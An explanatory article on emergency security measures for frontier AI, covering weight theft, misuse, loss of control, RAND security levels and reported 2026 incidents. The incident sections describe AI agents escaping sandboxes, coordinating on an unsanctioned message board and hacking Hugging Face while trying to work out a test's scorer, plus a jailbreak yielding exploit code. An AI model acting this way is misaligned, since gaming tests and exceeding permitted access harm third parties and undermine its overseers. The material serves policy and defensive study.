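# Emergency security measures for frontier AI development: what they would involve and how they have been proposed

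## What is an emergency security measure for frontier AI?

An emergency security measure for frontier AI is a step that a company or government takes to protect, restrict or stop one of the most capable AI systems because serious harm may be near and hard to reverse. Such steps are taken faster than company policy or law normally moves. A mild example would be a developer letting fewer employees copy a model's files after news of a break-in. The most drastic is a binding government order to switch a system off.

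A well-documented case began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on June 30 and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

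### Frontier models and their weights

The American policy research organization RAND (2024) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. The set of frontier models therefore changes over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026.

When training ends, the developer holds very large files containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. During training, the model makes predictions about an enormous body of text and other data, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats many times on thousands of specialized chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) working in step. RAND put the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at thousands of GPU-years,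 with a reported cost of $78 million. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a figure of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for a current frontier model.

Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it, because the weights no longer change and the machine only has to pass each request through them. Barnett estimates that a single cluster of a few GPUs is enough. A company with millions of customers still needs large data centers because it runs many copies at once. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), or about 750 words.

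This gap is the main reason so many security proposals concentrate on weights. A thief who copies them does not need the chips, data or research that went into making them. The thief still needs some computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer can watch for abuse and refuse requests on its own service, but someone with a private copy can run it without restriction. The developer also cannot count on getting the copy back. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, it is prohibitively difficult to check that every copy is gone.

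The large size of frontier model weights makes an unauthorized transfer somewhat easier to notice or block. RAND assumed in 2024 that these weights reach terabytes and would keep growing. The protection is limited, however, because a portable drive can hold the weights of the top open models, which come to about one terabyte by Barnett's figures.

Developers have secrets other than their weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak through a chat at a conference. A rival can also imitate a model without access to its files through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Securing the weights does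 not prevent this. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three US agencies accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. Some developers also publish their weights, and RAND points out that guarding particular copies of such open-weight models no longer has any value.

### Theft, misuse and loss of control

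Emergency planning for AI deals mostly with three kinds of event. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the US government's readiness against one scenario of each: a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, and an AI system escapes human control.

Theft means that someone obtains a copy without permission. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The thief may be an insider. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two recent insider cases. A former Google software engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and in October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege,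 hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Neither case involved weights, according to published accounts, but both show how much an employee can reach that an outside hacker cannot.

In a case of misuse, the model stays with its developer and the danger comes from a user. For example, someone with an ordinary account might find a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak", and then ask for help making a pathogen. The June restrictions on Anthropic followed a report of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The report was a warning, not an attack, and Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same things.

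Loss of control can occur without theft or malicious use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relied heavily on sandboxing, or running a system inside a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone cannot be trusted to contain highly capable models.

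Whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cyber-defense agency CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which defines an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI. The definition covers significant actions by AI agents that compromise the limits their operator has set, where neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to act. It therefore excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in its input. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent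 breaks into another company's network.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control much more strictly. In its definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The July break-in meets the agencies' definition but not this stricter one, because OpenAI could restructure its research systems afterwards and continue training models in them. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and that other frameworks use broader ones than his, so any claim that loss of control has already happened depends on the definition it uses.

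The three kinds of event can overlap. A thief may steal weights to misuse the model, and an AI agent might copy its own weights to a machine outside the developer's reach, which resembles theft but is caused by a loss of control. The agencies' guidance tells developers to pay particular attention to channels through which such copying could happen. The three kinds of event still need different defenses. Guarding the weights does little against a jailbreak by a paying customer, and a better filter on customers' requests is useless once a thief is running the model on his own hardware.

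### When a measure comes, and who takes it

Some measures are precautions that a developer or government adopts before any particular danger has appeared. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers give an agent access only to what its task requires and send any network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. Wasil and colleagues want the government to ensure that model weights are properly protected before sufficiently capable systems exist. They argue that theft would weaken every later response.

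An interim safeguard is a temporary protection against an already apparent danger, used until something permanent replaces it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer built-in restrictions than Fable 5, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a policy it ties to the current state of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring and internet security. The policy could presumably change if those improve.

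Once an incident is under way, the aim shifts to containment, which Gruetzemacher defines as the steps needed to stop an ongoing loss-of-control incident. He adds that containing a system does not necessarily mean destroying it. His scale of measures starts with closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and automatic kill switches. At the most extreme end, governments would shut down power infrastructure and accept catastrophic side effects to avoid something worse.

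Responding to an incident is different from reporting it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes response as a real-time effort by internal teams and affected parties to contain the damage and recover. Reporting is formally notifying an authority within a set period after the event. A company could report on time and still have no means of stopping the system, and the slides warn against assuming that companies required to report incidents will be able to respond to them.

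Emergency managers in other fields work with similar stages. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that China's Emergency Response Law covers the stages of prevention, early warning, response and reconstruction, and that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

The developer has the most direct control because it holds the weights, runs the training and can terminate an agent's session. A cloud provider owns computers on which models run, and often sells access to other companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to Fable 5 through their clouds, so restoring it in July meant switching it back on there too. In principle, a provider could also cut off a dangerous system if the developer would not or could not.

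A government usually acts through these companies. In June, the government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Anthropic then carried out the shutdown itself. A government may also make a request instead of giving an order. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the company as complying under protest.

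### How emergency measures differ from routine rules and from a general pause

A routine security rule applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Examples include background checks for staff and, more ambitiously, a licensing system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency powers, which may let a government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, with "approval regulation", which would try to prevent the emergency far in advance. Under approval regulation, which is based on the American systems for certifying aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, a developer would need permission to train a model, to publish its weights, or to let outside software send it requests. The developer would have to present its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before development began.

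In an emergency, someone has to act before the evidence is complete, on a model that already exists and may have many users. In the June case, the government restricted the models first. The joint review of the Amazon report came in the following two weeks, along with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The same technique may be used as a routine measure or an emergency one. Letting only a few engineers read a model's weights is routine if it is a company's standing policy, but it is an emergency measure if the company imposes the limit overnight because it has found an intruder in its network.

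A general pause on AI is also a different kind of proposal. In the version Barnett describes, states would prohibit all training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, restrict some research and inspect one another's compliance. The pause would take long preparation and be meant to last. It would leave existing models in use, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. The June directive, by contrast, made two existing models unavailable and left Anthropic's other models alone. According to the company, it covered only access, not training.

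Barnett points out, however, that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that wanted to suspend a single training run quickly would also have to know which data center to contact. Despite their name, OpenAI's pauses belong with the emergency and interim measures, because they bind one company and end when that company is satisfied with its safeguards.

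### The main measures

Most steps companies have taken or researchers have proposed fall under six headings. RAND grades the protection of model weights on five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateur attackers, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutdown orders.

| Measure | What it involves | Who acts | Usual timing |
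|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits on weights | Reducing the people, programs and machines that can read or copy a model's weights | Developer, cloud provider | Precautionary |
| Restricted release | Offering a model only to chosen users, or with some of its abilities blocked | Developer, sometimes at a government's request | Interim |
| Paused training | Stopping a training run until stronger safeguards are ready | Developer | Interim or during an incident |
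| Incident reporting | Notifying a government body of a serious incident within a set time | Developer | After discovery of an incident |
| Containment | Cutting access, isolating machines or suspending a model to limit harm | Developer, cloud provider | During an incident |
| Shutdown order | Instructing a company, with binding force, to slow, restrict, suspend or switch off a system | Government | During an incident, or when one appears close |

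## Why might ordinary rules come too late?

The case for emergency measures rests on five claims:

1. AI capabilities can jump within months.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them or the developer has published them.
3. Nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone.
4. Companies bear only part of the harm their models cause, so they have too little reason to prevent it.
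5. Legislation takes years.

If all five claims are true, a law passed at the normal pace could take effect after the harm it is meant to prevent. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and the one about legislation needs the most correction.

### How fast capabilities change

In June 2026, OpenAI used one of its models to find more than 24 exploits, or working methods of attack, that let a user with limited access take full control of a machine running Linux, a common operating system. A mid-October run with an upcoming model produced 948 such exploits at a cost of about $1.2 million, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. Both figures come from OpenAI. The set-ups differed, so better engineering around the model may explain part of the increase.

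The same system also writes patches, but a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Lohn (2026) points out that operators cannot easily restart some systems and that patches occasionally crash machines. Before operators install a patch, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. A training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 1,100 GPUs in two years at the slow rate, or about 3 at the fast rate. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power could therefore remain useful for years or be obsolete soon after it passes.

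Governments may also learn late of a jump in AI capabilities. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some unreleased models are supposedly far ahead of the public ones. Outsiders have few ways to check such accounts.

### What nobody can undo

Published weights are as hard to recall as stolen ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety constraints, and the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

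More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that governments should nonetheless not prohibit open-weight models, because defenders need them. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate the July breach after the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. This is a strong argument that publishing weights can be worth the risk, but it doesn't show that anyone can recall them once they are published.

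A rival that stole a frontier model might gain only a few months, because the copy does not improve by itself and Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. The risk of misuse lasts longer, because if a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear.

It is hard to verify that a model has been deleted, because developers train it on many chips at once and save numerous intermediate versions, which leaves copies in many places. Barnett adds that an attacker might extract weights by exploiting physical signals from the hardware, and that a developer who wanted to keep a secret copy could do this more easily than an outsider. Even an honest developer might be unable to prove to a foreign government that it had deleted everything. The problem is less severe within one country, where the government can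 inspect a company's machines and question its staff under threat of punishment, but it still could not be certain.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, includes these points in a broader argument that governments may one day decide to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how reversible each is.

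| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued gains in training efficiency; new AI methods or heavier use of computing at inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release or theft of its weights; release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
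| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the political obstacles are reversible. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, so a country that refuses inspections today could accept them later. The worst technical outcomes, however, cannot be reversed. Barnett thinks that if a dangerous model could acquire computing power and copy itself, even electromagnetic pulses, an extreme countermeasure that RAND has explored, might not stop it, because some data centers are shielded.

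These ratings are judgments, and Barnett concedes that no clear "points of no return" exist. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, for instance. He concludes that governments should act early. One weakness of this reasoning is that it would justify acting early at almost any date, since no observation could show that the threshold is still far away. He answers that the steps he recommends impose relatively little burden now. These steps include tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

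Most of those steps, however, are preparation. An emergency order cannot unpublish a research result or locate chips that nobody has tracked. It is most useful after a dangerous model exists and before copies leave the developer's control. Barnett's argument therefore supports emergency measures during that period, but it gives at least as much support to slower work that has to begin beforehand.

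### Who bears the harm, and how slowly the law moves

OpenAI alone decided which safeguards to use in the test that led to the July breach. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it lost private data and credentials and had to investigate the intrusion. Economists would call this an externality, because one party took the risk and another bore part of the harm.

Incentives may explain only some of what went wrong, because even a company with every reason to prevent a breach could overlook warning signs or fail to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May,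 but that the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a continuing threat to public safety, according to Inc. Russia. He wants a court to make the company change how it tests models. OpenAI denies systematic neglect and says all major developers face such risks. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe that costs more than the company can pay.

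The record fits the claim that legislation is slow. In April, Lohn saw few bills and fewer laws that would require AI companies to adopt specific cybersecurity measures, and he called the requirements in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act generic. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach, but a bill must still pass before it takes effect. International rules are further behind. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

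But governments can sometimes act without a new law, as they did with the June restrictions on Anthropic, which came within days. Lohn cites another precedent, the cybersecurity directives that the Transportation Security Administration imposed on pipelines and railways under both the Biden and Trump administrations. He suggests that CISA might be able to do the same for AI developers.

Nobody can plan for improvised action. In an August letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), senators warned that the government might restrict a leading model at any time, without notice and under unpublished requirements. Developers might then delay releases and customers might avoid American models, which would help Chinese competitors. So the fifth claim is true of legislation but not of government action in general. The government already has fast powers, but they are unpredictable, which is a reason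 to write better ones in advance.

### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence about the July breach comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, working on contract, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and reasoning text that agents produced while working.

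The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer in a cybersecurity test worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, but they gained nothing because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

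The breach is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its own agents. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, but OpenAI did not connect them to the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Most of the activity was driven by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

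The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want to cause harm or can resist a shutdown. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model's weights. The investigation was also limited because METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read the transcripts, and some of the activity was missing from its data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that, except where noted, the company withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

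Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations going back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured those evaluations, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model can defeat a working barrier. Members of Congress cited both companies' disclosures in an August letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

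The Australian case is harder to assess. In *What Also Happened*, the AI blogger Zvi mentions in a single line that OpenAI's models got into data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The California lawsuit also lists Australian government sites among those affected. If the account is right, agents can reach sensitive government records as well as technology companies. The account does not establish how many people's records were involved or whether anyone was harmed.

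Counts of the incidents vary widely. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. California's lawsuit cites at least 80 incidents involving OpenAI alone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands. That last figure is not a count of successful break-ins. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in less than a quarter of the cases on Manifold's list, so it is difficult to tell how many had the same origin.

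### What is known about theft

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The nearest cases are the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited. The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place and a careful thief would try to leave no sign.

The evidence about insiders is stronger, although it concerns other secrets. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer on charges that included economic espionage, PixelMind AI reports. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned executives and the board about weak internal security, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Much of the company's code sat in one shared store, where employees could read technical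 details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that this store does not contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October, who has not been convicted, allegedly also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia.

Lohn traces Chinese espionage against American companies from the Titan Rain attacks on defense contractors, more than twenty years ago, to the theft of technology companies' intellectual property in Operation Aurora in 2009. He thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Those reasons have grown because the best models now give an advantage in hacking, and because a government that wants to test a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos has to steal it. But he calls China's incentives mixed. The country blocks American AI services and, as of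 April, had not bought the American chips that Washington had made available. His testimony is evidence that China has the ability and a growing motive to steal AI, but not that it has done so.

Distillation is the most widely alleged route. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of it. Lohn says it is unclear whether the practice violates American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage, and a Senate bill introduced in April would address it.

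Criminals also steal access to models. In March 2026, attackers took a digital key from METR and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR did not notice at first because its normal usage was so high and it had set no spending limit on the key. A developer can cancel a stolen key, so this kind of theft is much easier to reverse than a theft of weights.

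### The sceptics' case and the replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited government, doubts that the July breach was a case of AI going rogue. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". The test did require hacking, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. Some of the 898 tasks may also have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that these impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. If so, better tests might prevent a repeat without any new government power.

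OpenAI told the agents to attack a test target, but Hugging Face was not one. METR found that agents joined the attack even though their own reasoning text identified it as outside the assigned task. People will also give agents impossible jobs outside a laboratory, usually without knowing it. Bernstein's explanation is useful for preventing another incident, but it doesn't show that the agents were instructed to carry out the breach.

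This reply does not address Thierer's separate objection that the government is very unlikely to be able to use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The July timeline supports him, since no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack it had not yet noticed. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Forecasts are another source of doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In April, Lohn told the commission that the risk of AI substantially boosting China's hacking was so far more hypothetical than realized, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. These statements concern different dangers,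 but together they give legislators little help in setting a deadline.

Officials can also see an AI emergency where none exists. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that a technology contact suspected "SI". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the outages had ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. Mullin was 98 percent certain that they were not cyberattacks. Still, the AI Kill Switch Act would give his office the power to order a shutdown.

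Barnett would answer that uncertainty is a reason to act early when a mistake cannot be undone. This argument is persuasive for light measures such as tracking chips or tightening access to weights, but less so for a shutdown, which immediately places a large burden on people who rely on the model. A government can relax the lighter measures if the danger does not appear.

Reason also objects that Congress was reacting to a single incident. This was a fair criticism in July, and later disclosures have weakened but not removed it, because many of the best-described cases come from two companies and from similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives the best reason not to wait for a larger sample. She was one of the investigators, and she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She now calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be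 the last one we get". If she is right, waiting for more cases could mean waiting for one that nobody can contain. That would justify acting on limited evidence, but not making the resulting powers permanent. Congress could let them expire unless the government showed, with newer evidence, that it still needed them.

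## What would it take to secure model weights quickly?

A developer that learned today of a plan to steal its model could improve its security within days by deleting spare copies of the weights, canceling most employees' access and slowing the connections leading out of the data center. Protecting the weights from a determined intelligence agency would take longer, because it would require chips with security features that manufacturers do not yet sell and a kind of data center that does not yet exist. Published plans allow roughly two to three years for this preparation.

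### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use the scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They collected 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups. Some are everyday hacking, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, training a spy to pass the company's job interviews, picking up faint signals from electronic equipment, and seizing the building by force. Some attacks are inexpensive, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device.

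The experts also estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. Each security level describes the protection a developer would need against one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
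| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of weights by staff, two approvals for sensitive code, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, formally verified hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers |

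A security layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. RAND asks for so many independent layers at the highest security level because a state may know of several secret software flaws and exploit them together.

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacker makes. Leading states can run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful they prioritize. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 operation to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise well ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

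RAND offers the levels as a guide, not as a pass-or-fail standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. There is little public evidence to settle this disagreement, because most attacks by well-funded states never become publicly known.

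The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which ones protect the weights most, so developers have no reliable shortlist. They also cannot make up for a weakness in one place by spending more in another, since a thief needs only one route to the weights.

### Reducing copies and access

Securing weights starts with an inventory, because a developer cannot guard copies it does not know about. Researchers may have copied the weights to another server for an experiment and left them there. At SL2, the developer keeps weights off laptops and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places and stops researchers from making more copies themselves, so a thief cannot get around the well-guarded servers by finding a neglected one. Researchers then have to work within the shared system even when a private copy would be quicker.

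The next step is to reduce the number of people with access. RAND's SL3 would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of the experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Removing people gives attackers fewer targets to bribe or impersonate, but those who keep access have to take over work their colleagues used to do themselves.

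Much of this conflict disappears if employees can use a model without being able to read its weights. For ordinary use, a small program can accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, the program can accept examples and correction signals without revealing the weights. The security team has to design these programs carefully, because someone could extract every weight by repeatedly calling a function that reports just one.

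Many existing tools would fail this test. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives users full access to the weights. A sudden lockdown would therefore interrupt some of the work that helps developers understand whether a model is safe. Researchers could continue this work in a room with an isolated network, running any code they liked as long as no phone or storage device went in or out, but they would have to travel to the room and share it.

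### Requiring two people, and vetting them

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to access-control code and putting it into effect. This prevents an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight.

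The two-person rule stops a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule does not stop two people who conspire, and it slows everyone down. The standard NIST guidance, which their draft reproduces, warns organizations to consider the rule's risks when public safety requires an immediate response. A sensible compromise for an AI developer would be to require two people's approval to copy a model but only one person's to stop it.

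RAND recommends background checks for all employees and a thorough screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Loyalty to the company is not enough protection, because a foreign agent can hide who he works for. He could tell an employee who finds the company too secretive that he works for a transparency campaign. Colleagues are sometimes a better safeguard than formal checks. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

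Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five tiers, with interviews of the employee and of references at the top two and restrictions that continue after the person leaves. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a state, and they leave open whether the government would have to help. Such a system would slow hiring and intrude further on employees' private lives. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, thinks it might require exceptions to employment law, and he sees a precedent in the rules for nuclear plants.

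### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor creates a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read, keeps the decryption key inside it, and runs only code that someone has reviewed and signed. The chip can also prove its identity and what software it is running to a remote computer before that computer sends it anything sensitive.

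RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of this technique, although in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks on the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

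They see two possible solutions to the problem of combined operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not rely on the main processor and checks the order of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. Alternatively, a developer could restrict its chips to a few large, verified operations, which would not require the manufacturer's help but would make the engineering harder. Either way, researchers could no longer write code and run it on the weights a minute later.

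### Capping outbound data

A frontier model's weights are very large, while most answers are short, so a developer can slow the theft of weights and still let answers through by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 gigabits a second, which a data center can easily reach, sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, it takes about nine days.

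Limiting outgoing bandwidth gives the developer time to notice a theft and cut the connection. If hardware enforces the limit, it applies even when nobody notices the theft. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth. An intruder who controls every computer in the building can change a software setting but not the capacity of a cable. The same limit would hinder an AI system that tried to copy its own weights to an outside machine.

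A thief sending weights at 10 megabits a second would need just over nine days to copy a one-terabyte model, which may still be too little time to catch the theft. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. RAND's SL4 is far stricter than a 10-megabit limit, and suggests that all connections together should carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits a second.

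Compression weakens any such limit. A model can work reasonably well with only four bits per weight, so a thief could shrink a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size before sending it. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that perhaps 25 percent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. The following times assume that the thief uses the whole connection without interruption.

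| What the thief takes from a 1-terabyte model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days | 20 years |
| A four-bit copy | 250 GB | 3 minutes | 2.3 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 14 hours | 15 months |

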